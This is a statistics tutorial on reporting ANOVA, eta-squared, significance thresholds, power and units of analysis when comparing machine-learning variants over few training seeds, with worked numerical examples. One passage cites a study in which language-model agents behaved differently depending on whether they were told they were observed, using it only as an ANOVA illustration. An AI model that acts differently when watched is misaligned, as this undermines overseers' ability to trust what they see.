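# Reporting ANOVA, eta-squared and significance thresholds when comparing machine-learning systems over few seeds

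## What an ANOVA report says: a worked example

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is a statistical method for judging whether the means of several groups differ by more than the variation within the groups would produce by itself. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, to compare crop yields under different treatments on plots of land that were never identical. Machine-learning researchers now use it in a similar way, with versions of an AI system as the treatments and training runs, which also vary, as the plots.

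The result usually appears as a single line. For three versions of a system, with five training runs of each, it might be:

F(2, 12) = 4.00, p = .047, η² = .40

A reader who knows the conventions concludes from a p-value below .05 that the three versions really differ. The difference also seems large, because the last figure, eta-squared, means that the choice of version accounts for 40% of the variation in the scores. Many readers also assume that the version with the highest mean beats the baseline, although nothing in the line supports that.

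Such reports are easy to find in recent AI research. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of how reliably language-model agents repeat their behaviour when they call software tools, compares models by one-way ANOVA (the form with a single factor, here the model) and uses η² as the effect size. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), on safety risks in groups of language-model agents, has a full table of results, including a row with F(2, 144) = 13.98, p < .001 and a partial η² of .163. Partial η² is the share of variation an effect explains after setting aside whatever the study's other factor explains. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) has the same experimental layout as the one reported in the line above, with three ways of governing a population of agents and five seeds for each, but it compares them in pairs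 without first running an ANOVA.

### Why the same code gives different scores

Neural network training typically starts from random weights and uses the training examples in a random order, and some methods also add random noise at every step. A pseudo-random number generator produces this randomness, and the seed is the number that sets the generator's starting point. Changing only the seed produces a different network and so, usually, a different score. A variant is one of the systems being compared, and a run is one complete, independent training of a variant with one seed, summarised by one score.

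Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, treat a model's performance as a distribution rather than a single value. They trained image classifiers and forecasting models in 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, for a total of 18,600 runs. According to them, most studies use three to ten seeds.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times and scored each copy by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Lower is better. The copies' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. The team then varied one source of chance at a time. With everything random, the standard deviation between runs was 0.438. It was 0.336 when only the noise in the training loss varied, 0.294 for the initial weights alone and 0.221 for data order alone. Each source alone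 reproduces half or more of the full spread, so fixing one of them removes less than one might hope. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 with both initial weights and data order random, 0.0076 with only the weights random and 0.0072 with only the order random. Each estimate rests on five models, which is too few to rank the two sources but enough to suggest that either one alone produces most of the variation.

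Training runs with the same seed may still give different results. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a graphics processor working in parallel may change that order from one run to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two further causes in the software, automatic selection among algorithms and atomic operations, in which parallel threads update the same memory location one after another. Dufour and colleagues retrained their generator 24 times with every seed held constant. The weights still differed by 5 to 6% of their size in most cases, but the standard deviation of the FID was only 0.047, about a tenth of the standard deviation with new seeds.

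An ANOVA of variants uses this spread between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against replacing it with the score's variation from one checkpoint to the next within a single run, or with the uncertainty that comes from a test set of limited size.

### From fifteen scores to F = 4.00

The line at the start comes from the invented data below. A is a baseline, and B and C each change one component of it. The score could be the percentage of test tasks solved. All fifteen runs use different seeds, and each system's scores are listed in ascending order, so scores in the same column are not paired.

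| Variant | Scores of the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 60, 64, 66, 68, 72 | 66 |
| B | 64, 68, 70, 72, 76 | 70 |
| C | 68, 72, 74, 76, 80 | 74 |

The mean of all fifteen scores, the grand mean, is 70. ANOVA splits the variation around it into two parts. Kroes and Finley (2023), in *Demystifying Omega Squared*, a guide to effect sizes for psychologists, give the formulas. Write Yᵢⱼ for the score of run i of variant j, Mⱼ for the mean of that variant, nⱼ for its number of runs and M for the grand mean. Then:

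- SS between = Σⱼ nⱼ(Mⱼ − M)²
- SS within = Σⱼ Σᵢ (Yᵢⱼ − Mⱼ)²

SS stands for sum of squares. The variant means differ from the grand mean by −4, 0 and 4, and each variant has five seeds, so the between-variant SS is 5 × 16 + 5 × 0 + 5 × 16 = 160. Within variant A, the scores differ from the variant's mean by −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6, and the squares of these differences add up to 80. B and C have the same spread, so the within-variant SS is 3 × 80 = 240. The two parts add up to the total SS, 400.

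A sum of squares grows with the number of terms in it, so the next step divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of distances that can vary freely. The three distances between the variant means and the grand mean must add up to zero, so any two determine the third, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom. By the same reasoning, each variant's five runs contribute 4, for a total of 12. In general, k variants and N runs give k − 1 and N − k degrees of freedom, which are the numbers in brackets after F.

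| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between variants | 160 | 2 | 80 |
| Within variants | 240 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 14 | |

The mean square within variants, 20, estimates the variance from run to run, and its square root, about 4.5 points, estimates the standard deviation. If the three variants were equally good, the mean square between variants would estimate the same variance, because averages of five runs have one fifth the variance of single runs and the formula multiplies by 5. The ratio of the two mean squares, F, should then be near 1. Real differences between variants increase it. Here, F = 80/20 = 4.00.

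Eta-squared uses the same sums of squares but not the degrees of freedom: η² = SS between / SS total = 160/400 = .40. It describes these fifteen scores and tends to overestimate what many more runs would show.

F and η² are easy to confuse. If each score in the table occurred twice, giving ten runs per variant with the same means and pattern of scatter, the sums of squares would double to 320 and 480, η² would stay at .40, and F would rise to 9.00. A large F can therefore come from a large difference or from many observations, and readers need the degrees of freedom to tell which. Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025) omit the degrees of freedom in *Toward Explainable Offline RL*. They compared the internal representations of three versions of a reinforcement-learning system, published a table of F and p, and inferred "large effect sizes" from the F values. One entry is F = 10.69, with a p-value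 of .011. These values fit 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, which would give an η² of .78, but the same F with 2 and 144 degrees of freedom would give an η² of .13.

### The p-value and the threshold

The null hypothesis is that all three variants have the same true mean, which is the mean over all possible seeds. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis holds, of an F at least as large as the one observed. Calculating p from F relies chiefly on the assumptions that the runs are independent and that scores are roughly normally distributed around each mean, with the same spread. Software normally does the calculation, but with exactly three groups, p is simply (SS within / SS total) raised to the power of half the within-variant degrees of freedom, which here gives 0.6⁶ = .047. If the variants were equally good, about one experiment in 21 would still give an F of 4.00 or more.

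A p-value of 0.047 means that if the variants were equal, 4.7% of such experiments would give an F statistic at least as large as the one observed. It doesn't mean that there is a 4.7% chance that the variants are equal, because that chance would also depend on how plausible a difference was before the experiment.

Researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below a threshold, α, which they should fix before seeing the data. The customary α is .05. With 2 and 12 degrees of freedom, this corresponds to an F of 3.89, which the example barely exceeds. If the best run of variant C, which has the highest mean, had scored 84 instead of 80, F would have dropped to 3.87 and p would have risen to .0504. The result would no longer have been significant even though C had done better, because the extra four points add more to the scatter within C than to the distance between C and the other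 variants. With α at .01, significance would have required an F of 6.93.

### Two kinds of error, power and confidence intervals

A significance test can give the wrong result in two ways. A type I error, or false positive, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. The threshold sets its rate, so a laboratory that repeatedly compares sets of equally good variants at α = .05 will find a significant difference in about one in twenty comparisons. A type II error is a non-significant result when a difference exists. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error, and calculating it requires specifying the size of the difference. Suppose the true means are 66, 70 and 74 and the true run-to-run variance is 20, as in the table. With five runs per variant, the test has a power of about .60, so about 40% of experiments will produce a type II error.

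*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports what looks like a real difference missed because there were too few seeds. On one noisy test environment, a comparison of a new method with four baselines over five seeds found no significant difference. With fifteen seeds, the difference was significant against every baseline, at p < .002. To see why the first test had failed, the researchers resampled the five scores for each method, scaled to a common level, and made the baseline's scores 1.5 times as large as the new method's. They ran the test on 4,000 such simulations. (They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of means, but power works in the same way.) The test detected the difference in 33% of simulations with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These figures are rough because they come from resampling only five scores per method. Still, a test that misses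 a 50% difference two times out of three cannot show that two methods are alike. Similarly, in the governance experiment with three modes and five seeds, two modes differed by a full standard deviation on one score, but the p-value was .22.

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty in the units of the score. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For variant A, the interval is the observed mean plus or minus a multiplier times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 66 ± 2.78 × 4.47/√5, or about 60.4 to 71.6. For C, it is 68.4 to 79.6. The two intervals overlap a little, but the overlap alone doesn't show whether A and C differ, because the difference between them has its own interval.

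The multiplier comes from the t distribution and rises steeply when there are few runs, because few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares four variants of a language model with three seeds each, which gives a multiplier of 4.30. With three runs instead of five and the same spread, the mean of variant A would be uncertain by 11 points in either direction instead of 5.6.

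### What the omnibus result leaves open

The F-test is an omnibus test, meaning that it tests the single hypothesis that all the means are equal. Rejecting that hypothesis means that at least one variant differs from another, but doesn't identify which. The numbers in the line would be the same if A and C had swapped scores, so that the baseline scored highest, or if A and B had tied at 67.7 and only C, at 74.6, had differed.

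Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, staged 100 debates among language-model agents and gave the agents one of five descriptions of who, if anyone, was observing them. The agents' vocabulary became more varied over a debate, and the size of the increase differed across the five conditions, with F(4, 94) = 2.79 and p = .031. The degrees of freedom correspond to 99 debates because the researchers dropped an incomplete one. A follow-up test that allows for the number of comparisons found a difference in only one of the ten pairs of conditions, between agents under strict observation by university researchers and agents with a university audience that did not monitor them. The significant overall result is not evidence of a difference in any particular one of the other nine pairs.

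The line also omits the size of the difference in points. An η² of .40 fits a gap of 8 points between A and C with a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.5, or a gap of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.45. Someone deciding whether C is worth the extra computation needs the means, and even those can be unreliable with few seeds. *ε-SegFormer* (2026) describes a system that labels structures in electron-microscope images and is trained with the central patch of each image view hidden. Leaving the patch visible lowered the accuracy score with all three seeds, by 0.0181, 0.0035 and 0.0014, so a team that ran only the first seed could have reported an effect about thirteen times as large as a team that ran only the third.

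Whether new seeds would give the same result is also unknown until someone runs them. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) tested this in a study of how well three families of robot bodies learn when nobody resets the robot between attempts. Its observations are the robot bodies, so it could repeat the whole ANOVA for each training seed. The F values were 5.02, 4.90 and 3.24, with p-values of .008, .009 and .043, and the three families came out in the same order each time. This is good support for the ordering, and it also shows how much a p-value can change when only the seed changes. Variants A, B and C have only one set of fifteen runs. Even if their observed means were exactly right, a repeat with fifteen new seeds would miss the .05 threshold four times in ten.

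## Deciding what counts as one observation

The 12 in F(2, 12) comes from counting fifteen runs as fifteen observations. Each run also produces many numbers, such as a result for every test question or a loss at every training step. A team that enters these into the ANOVA as separate observations gets a larger N and usually a smaller p-value. The unit of analysis is what a test counts as one independent observation, and the right unit depends on what the team's claim is about.

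### Trained models and training methods

A company that has trained variants A and C once each may only want to know which of the two models to deploy. It won't retrain them, so the remaining uncertainty is about how they would do on questions outside the test set. The unit of observation is then the test question, and one training run of each variant is enough.

A claim that method C beats method A is wider because it covers runs that other people will do later with other seeds, so each run counts as one observation. You can learn a lot about one trained model by testing it on ten thousand questions, but nothing about how much a model trained with another seed would differ from it.

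Researchers can answer some questions with a single run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives the example of memorisation, where researchers compare a model's behaviour on documents that were in its training data and documents that were not. The documents are the units, and there can be very many of them. But the training documents all act on the same weights, so training on one may change how the model treats another.

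Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, wanted to make a claim about a type of model but had enough computing power for only one run per condition. They trained the small language model GPT-2 on ordinary English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English with a negation placed according to the number of words. The final losses on their smaller dataset were 0.83, 1.81 and 1.63. With three variants and three runs, N − k is zero, so F can't be calculated because there is no measure of variation within each variant. They therefore reported the losses without a formal test and called for at least five seeds per condition. They also ran exploratory t-tests on the losses at successive training steps, but warned that these steps are not independent observations. Having only one run per condition matters most on their larger dataset, where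 the final loss was 2.81 for ordinary English and 2.73 for the negation rule, because single runs can't show whether a gap of that size would persist with a new seed.

### Noise from seeds and noise from test items

Even when the run is the unit, its score depends on the test questions as well as on the seed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two with a two-level model. The true quality of a run is the method's mean plus a seed effect with variance σ². The measured score differs from that true quality because the test contains a limited number of items, and this adds item noise with an average variance v. If every run gets its own random set of test items, then:

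- variance of one run's score = σ² + v
- variance of the mean of n runs = (σ² + v)/n

More test items reduce only v, while more runs reduce both terms.

Suppose each of the fifteen runs is scored by its average over 20 test episodes, drawn afresh for each run, and single-episode results have a standard deviation of 10 within a run. The item-noise variance of each score is then 100/20 = 5. The run-to-run variance in the ANOVA table was 20, which leaves about 15 for the seeds.

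| Design for one variant | Variance of one run's score | Standard error of the variant's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 20 episodes each | 20 | 2.00 |
| 5 runs, 80 episodes each | 16.25 | 1.80 |
| 5 runs, unlimited episodes | 15 | 1.73 |
| 10 runs, 20 episodes each | 20 | 1.41 |

Five extra runs help more than any number of extra episodes, but whether this holds elsewhere depends on the relative size of the two terms. In one of Knopov and Shvai's case studies, which compares two ways of training an image classifier, item noise was about 14% of the run-to-run variance, though this estimate is very uncertain because there were only two runs per method. They also analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed in their pretraining seed. After further training, the standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.2 percentage points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1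 on a third, so a team can't assume that seed variance measured on one task will hold on another.

The spread between run scores already contains both kinds of noise, so an ANOVA on run scores needs no separate estimate of either. The analyst still has to decide what the test items represent. In most benchmark comparisons every run answers the same questions, so the result describes the difference between methods on that particular set. The choice of questions doesn't add to the spread between runs if it affects all of them alike, which can make the spread surprisingly small. When classifying film reviews as positive or not, all 25 BERT copies got the same 82% of the 872 questions right. A formula that treats each answer as a separate coin toss gives an item variance 3.6 times as large as the observed variance between runs. Adding it to the observed variance would overstate the variance for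 that benchmark more than fourfold.

A claim about all questions of the same kind requires more than repeated runs on the same 872 questions. Those questions might suit one method, and Knopov and Shvai point out that such an advantage neither shrinks with more runs nor shows up in the spread between them. Researchers can estimate its likely size by resampling the questions along with the runs, or avoid the problem by drawing new questions for each run. Neither approach shows whether the benchmark resembles the intended use. Testing that requires several benchmarks, with task as a further factor in the analysis.

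Resampling only the questions, by contrast, gives intervals that are too narrow for comparing methods, because they leave out seed noise. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, these 95% intervals contained the true difference between two methods only about 53% of the time when the seed noise was large. Adding runs didn't help, because it narrowed the intervals further without accounting for seed noise. Such an interval is valid for the company choosing between two finished models, but not for a claim about methods.

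### How fifteen runs become 300 observations

Counting repeated measurements of one run as if they were independent runs is pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, describes a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run with one seed. The experiment has still been done only once. The guide recommends counting observations at the level where the random conditions are redrawn.

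In the example, the mistake would be to enter all 15 × 20 = 300 episodes into the ANOVA as separate observations. The variation now has three parts:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between variants | 3,200 | 2 | 1,600 |
| Between runs of the same variant | 4,800 | 12 | 400 |
| Between episodes of the same run | 28,500 | 285 | 100 |
| Total | 36,500 | 299 | |

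The first two sums of squares are the old 160 and 240 multiplied by 20, since each run now appears 20 times. The third is 285 × 10². An ordinary one-way ANOVA doesn't account for which episodes belong to which run, so it combines the second and third into a single error term, 33,300/297 = 112. This gives F(2, 297) = 1,600/112 = 14.3, and the p-value drops from .047 to about one in a million, although no more models have been trained. With 200 episodes per run and the same fifteen scores, F would be about 138.

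The error term of 112 is too small for the comparison. If the variants were equally good, the mean square between variants would be close to the mean square between runs, here 400, so F would typically be around 3.6. If the true variances were 15 for seeds and 100 for episodes, as assumed here, about 43% of experiments with three equally good variants would be significant at α = .05. Dividing by the mean square between runs corrects this and gives F = 1,600/400 = 4.00 again, with 2 and 12 degrees of freedom. When all runs have the same number of episodes, as here with 20, averaging the episodes of each run first gives exactly the same test.

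Eta-squared moves the opposite way, from .40 to 3,200/36,500 = .09, because the total now includes the variation between episodes. Both figures are correct, but .40 is a share of the variation among run averages and .09 is a share of the variation among single episodes, so readers can't compare η² across papers without knowing the unit of observation.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) shows the effect on real data. It planned in advance to compare two training objectives over 90 pairs of scores for each base model. But the pairs included two scores from each trained run, one for each of two rules for choosing a checkpoint, and the paper estimates that counting every pair as independent overstates the sample size about tenfold. The differences crossed the significance threshold with that count, but not with the paper's more cautious one. Fixing the analysis in advance had not made its unit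 of observation correct, and the researchers kept it only as a warning.

Averaging first is the usual way to avoid the problem. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four language models write political replies in the voice of eight personas on 180 topics, producing 5,760 replies for each of two types of conversation. Olejnik averaged over the topics before testing for differences between models. This left 32 observations, one for each combination of persona and model, and gave the tests 3 and 28 degrees of freedom. The models were already trained, so the analysis doesn't involve training seeds. Instead, the tests check whether the models differ by more than the personas do.

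The right level isn't always the seed, and it may differ between measurements in the same paper. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) makes many interventions on each network but counts only the seeds as observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) samples many answers to each prompt but counts groups of matching prompts for most of its results. For one measurement, counting every answer would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold. The paper notes that reviewers miss this error because the estimate stays the same and only its interval shrinks.

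A paper can accept this principle and still not apply it throughout. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tests game-playing agents with ten seeds and three episodes per seed. For most games, it averages each seed's three episodes before computing intervals, on the grounds that episodes from one seed are not independent. For MineSweeper, however, it computes the intervals from all 30 episodes. Those intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7 if a seed's three episodes always gave the same result, but not if the episodes were independent.

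Complete runs can also be too closely related to count as separate observations. The BERT collection contains 125 fine-tuned models, five from each of the 25 pretrained copies. On two of the three tasks, the scores of models from the same copy had a correlation of .38, so the 125 models estimate the average score about as precisely as 50 independent ones would. Knopov and Shvai conclude that a run must include every random stage that the compared methods would repeat. If a comparison of pretraining methods uses only one pretrained copy per method, it has a sample of one for each method, however many times it repeats the fine-tuning.

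### Using the same seeds for every variant

So far, all fifteen runs have had different seeds. A common alternative is to choose five seeds and train every variant with each of them. This is called blocking, or pairing when there are only two variants. Fisher used blocking in his field trials. Neighbouring plots have similar soil, so trying every treatment within each block of land can remove differences in soil from the comparison.

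Here are the same fifteen scores, now arranged as if they came from five shared seeds:

| Variant | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 72 | 66 |
| B | 64 | 70 | 68 | 76 | 72 | 70 |
| C | 72 | 68 | 76 | 74 | 80 | 74 |
| Seed mean | 65.3 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 70 |

Seed 1 is poor for A and B and below average for C, and seed 5 is good for all three. The seed means differ from the grand mean by −4.67, −2.67, 0, 2.67 and 4.67. Each seed mean is an average of three runs, so the sum of squares for seeds is three times the sum of the squared differences, or 173.3. Subtracting this from the old within-variant sum of 240 leaves a residual of 66.7.

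| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between variants | 160 | 2 | 80 |
| Between seeds | 173.3 | 4 | 43.3 |
| Residual | 66.7 | 8 | 8.33 |
| Total | 400 | 14 | |

F is now 80/8.33 = 9.6 with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom, and p is .007 instead of .047. The variants' means and η² haven't changed, but partial η², which excludes variation between seeds from the total, rises to .71.

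Blocking reduces the residual degrees of freedom from 12 to 8, because the five seed means use up four. If the seeds had explained only as much variation as chance would produce, the residual mean square would have stayed at 20 and F at 4.00, but the p-value would have risen to .0625 and the result would no longer be significant. In this example the residual mean square equals 20 × (1 − r), where r is the average correlation between variants across seeds. Here r is .58, and blocking lowers the p-value as long as r is above about .13.

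Olejnik's study tests the same eight personas under every model, but its ANOVA does not treat personas as blocks. In the published scores for ideological consistency in one type of conversation, which are rounded to one decimal, differences between personas account for about three quarters of the variation. Treating personas as blocks raises F for the models from about 0.2 to about 0.7. That is still far from significant, so the conclusion that the models differ little on this score stands, but the original test was much less sensitive than the data allowed.

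### When a shared seed makes no difference

Unlike a persona, which is the same for every language model, a seed does not give every variant the same conditions, because two variants may use its random numbers for different things. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two networks of different sizes, both started with seed 0. The larger network draws more random numbers for its initial weights, so the two generators are in different states by the time the environment draws its first number. The agents then start from different places and see different data. Giving the environment its own generator, separate from the agent's, lets both agents face the same starting conditions.

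The older advice in favour of pairing took the benefit more or less for granted. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) strongly recommended it, on the grounds that the standard deviation of the difference between two methods is at most the sum of their two standard deviations. That is true of any two quantities, including ones that pairing makes harder to compare. The relevant formula appears in Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*:

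Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

X and Y are the two methods' scores with the same seed, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Only a positive covariance makes the difference more precise. Du expects a positive covariance because both methods should score higher on easy data splits and lower on hard ones, but every seed in Du's own experiments uses the same split, so that reason doesn't apply there. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) states the condition more carefully. Pairing reduces the variance if the correlation is positive, has no effect if the correlation is zero, and increases the variance if the correlation is negative.

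Measured correlations are mixed. In the image-classifier case study, Knopov and Shvai compared the scores that the two methods gave to individual images. The correlation was .878 for runs with the same seed number and .876 for runs with different ones, so sharing the number had essentially no effect. In a collection of small image classifiers, accuracies across ten shared seeds correlated at −.23 when the optimiser changed and −.44 when the activation function changed, but ten pairs are too few to tell either correlation from zero. For BERT models trained further with two different learning rates, the correlation on the film-review task was .48 over 25 pairs. Both models in each pair started from the same pretrained copy, which is much more to share than a seed number.

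An experiment in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a negative correlation affects a comparison with three seeds. The paper compares VEP-RL, its reinforcement learning method for models that answer questions about images, with an existing method, DAPO. Each score is an average accuracy over the same 14 benchmarks.

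| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |

DAPO's best seed is VEP-RL's worst, so the differences vary more than either method's scores do. The paired t-test divides the mean difference, 3.15, by its standard error, 0.35, and gives t(2) = 9.0 and p = .012. A test that treats the six runs as unrelated has a standard error of 0.27 and gives t(4) = 11.7 and p = .0003. The 95% interval for the gain is above zero in both tests, at 1.64 to 4.65 points with pairing and 2.40 to 3.89 without. The paired interval is wider because its standard error is larger and it has 2 degrees of freedom instead of 4.

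The correlation between the two columns is −.69, but with three pairs that is compatible with almost any true value. There is little reason to expect a strong positive correlation. All six runs start from the same pretrained model, and the seed controls only the order of the training questions and the random sampling of answers. Once the two methods have updated the weights differently, the same random numbers lead to different answers. DAPO also filters its training questions during the run, so the two methods probably soon stop training on the same questions at the same time.

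With very few seeds, some paired tests can't reach significance. Du's protocol uses a test that randomly flips the signs of the per-seed differences. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 2/8 = .25, and none of Du's comparisons went meaningfully below it. Du suggests that the protocol can detect moderate effects from five seeds upward, but with five the minimum is 2/32 = .0625, so the test needs at least six to reach significance at α = .05.

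Researchers have to choose between the paired and unpaired analyses before they see the scores. The fifteen scores gave p = .047 without blocks and .007 with them, while the unpaired test gave the stronger result on the six scores of the VEP-RL experiment. If two variants are equally good and their runs are unrelated, each test alone has a false-positive rate of 5%, but a team that runs both and reports the lower p-value has a rate between 5% and 10%. When runs are matched by seed, the paired test is the safer plan because it remains valid whatever the sign of the correlation, whereas an unpaired test understates the uncertainty if the correlation is truly negative. Xiao and colleagues reported the paired result, although the unpaired one would have looked stronger. A team that doubts that sharing seeds makes its variants' scores correlated can instead give every run its own seed and keep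 the unpaired test's extra degrees of freedom.

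## Working out how many seeds are needed

Once a team has decided what counts as a run and how it will analyse the scores, it can use a power analysis to work out how many runs it needs. The team chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and estimates the standard deviation between runs of the same variant, σ. It sets α and the desired power, usually .05 and .80, and solves for the number of runs per variant, n.

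### From the smallest useful gain to a number of runs

The first choice, δ, should be the smallest gain that would change the team's decision. If variant C costs twice as much to train as A, and the team would adopt it only for a gain of at least 4 points, then δ is 4. The gain seen in a few early runs is a poor substitute because it may be far from the true gain. It is also likely to be biased upward, since a team is more likely to go ahead when the early estimate happens to be too large.

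For two variants with normally distributed scores and equal spread, the number of runs per variant is approximately:

n ≈ 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²/δ²

Here β is the probability of a type II error, so power is 1 − β. The two z values come from the standard normal distribution and are 1.96 for α = .05 and 0.84 for a power of .80. The difference between two means of n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n) and is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80% of observed differences lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. For 80% of them to be significant, the true difference δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving δ = 2.80σ√(2/n) for n gives the formula. With these values of α and power, it reduces to 15.7(σ/δ)². In the running example σ² is 20, so detecting a 4-point gain of C over A takes 15.7 × 20/16, or about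 20 runs of each.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then requires 16 runs per variant, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma infers that most small gains reported in reinforcement learning, typically from one or three seeds, rest on too few runs by this calculation.

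That inference depends heavily on the 5 points. The BERT copies described earlier had standard deviations of 0.5 points on one language task and 6.1 on another. Detecting a 2-point gain would take three runs per variant on the first task and about 146 on the second.

Stricter standards require more runs. The multiplier of 15.7 rises to 21.0 for a power of .90, or to 23.4 for α = .01. The formula also assumes that σ is known, whereas a t-test estimates it from the same runs. For a gap of one standard deviation, an exact calculation therefore gives 17 runs instead of 16. The correction matters more when fewer runs are needed. For a gap of two standard deviations, the formula gives 4 runs, but the exact calculation gives 6.

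A team can also reduce σ. Verma recommends fixed decoding settings, a larger test set and strict rules for extracting answers, which reduce measurement noise but not the differences between seeds. In one of Verma's comparisons, training with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. But compression changes the system being studied, and an early claim that it did not reduce quality, based on one seed, was not supported when more seeds were run. Sharing seeds between variants multiplies the required number by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their scores. Since r is often close to zero, a team shouldn't assume that sharing seeds will reduce the number needed without evidence.

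### Power of the omnibus test

With three or more variants the test statistic is F. If all the true means are equal, F follows the ordinary F distribution, from which the p-value comes. If they differ, it follows a noncentral F distribution, which has the same degrees of freedom but lies further to the right. The size of the shift depends on the noncentrality parameter, λ:

- f = √(Σⱼ(μⱼ − μ)²/k)/σ
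- λ = N f²

μⱼ is the true mean of variant j and μ is the average of these means. The quantity f, known as Cohen's f, is the spread of the true means measured in run-to-run standard deviations. Power is the share of the noncentral distribution that lies beyond the critical value.

The earlier power of .60 assumed true means of 66, 70 and 74 and a variance of 20. The squared distances of these means from 70 add up to 32, so f² = (32/3)/20 = .533, f = .73 and λ = 15 × .533 = 8. Over many experiments, F would average 6.0, compared with 1.2 if the means were equal. It would exceed its critical value of 3.89 in about 60% of experiments, which gives the power of .60.

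Converting f into points requires assuming a pattern for the means. If B lies halfway between A and C, the gap from A to C is f × σ × √6, or about 11 points for each unit of f in the example. If A and B are equal and only C differs, a smaller gap gives the same f. The gap is then 3.8 points instead of 4.4 at f = 0.4, and 9.5 instead of 11 at f = 1.0. For a given gap between best and worst, the halfway pattern gives the lowest power, so it is the safe choice for planning. The table assumes the halfway pattern, three variants and α = .05.

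| Runs per variant | f = 0.4 (4.4 points from A to C) | f = 0.73 (8 points) | f = 1.0 (11 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .12 | .31 | .53 |
| 5 | .21 | .60 | .87 |
| 8 | .35 | .85 | .99 |
| 10 | .44 | .93 | above .99 |
| 22 | .82 | above .99 | above .99 |

To reach a power of .80 for the 8-point pattern, a team would have needed to train each variant eight times instead of five. For the 4.4-point pattern, it would need 22 runs of each variant, or 66 in total. A t-test comparing only A and C would reach the same power with 18 runs of each, or 36 in total, because it tests for one difference rather than any difference among three means.

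Many power calculators take eta-squared as input and convert it with f² = η²/(1 − η²). The conversion is correct for the population η², but the η² observed in a small sample is usually too high. Entering the observed .40 gives f = .82 and a recommendation of six runs per variant. If the true means are 66, 70 and 74 and the variance is 20, the population η² is .35, which requires eight runs per variant.

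### What simulations and repeated experiments found

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) noted that every deep reinforcement learning paper in a recent review had used five seeds or fewer. They compared two versions of an algorithm that teaches a simulated robot to run, one that explored by adding noise to the robot's actions and one that explored by adding noise to the network's parameters. Five pilot runs of each gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990 and a p-value of .10. They calculated that five runs of each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten runs of each 19% of the time. When they ran each version ten times, the difference was significant.

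The example shows the procedure well, but two choices in it lower the required number of runs. δ is the pilot's own difference, and the test is one-sided, meaning it tests for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have needed 13 runs of each.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured power by simulation. They drew two sets of scores from distributions a known distance apart, applied several tests at α = .05 and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The table shows their results with normally distributed scores for Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal spread.

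| Runs per variant | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .05 | .12 | .37 |
| 5 | .09 | .27 | .77 |
| 10 | .19 | .55 | .99 |

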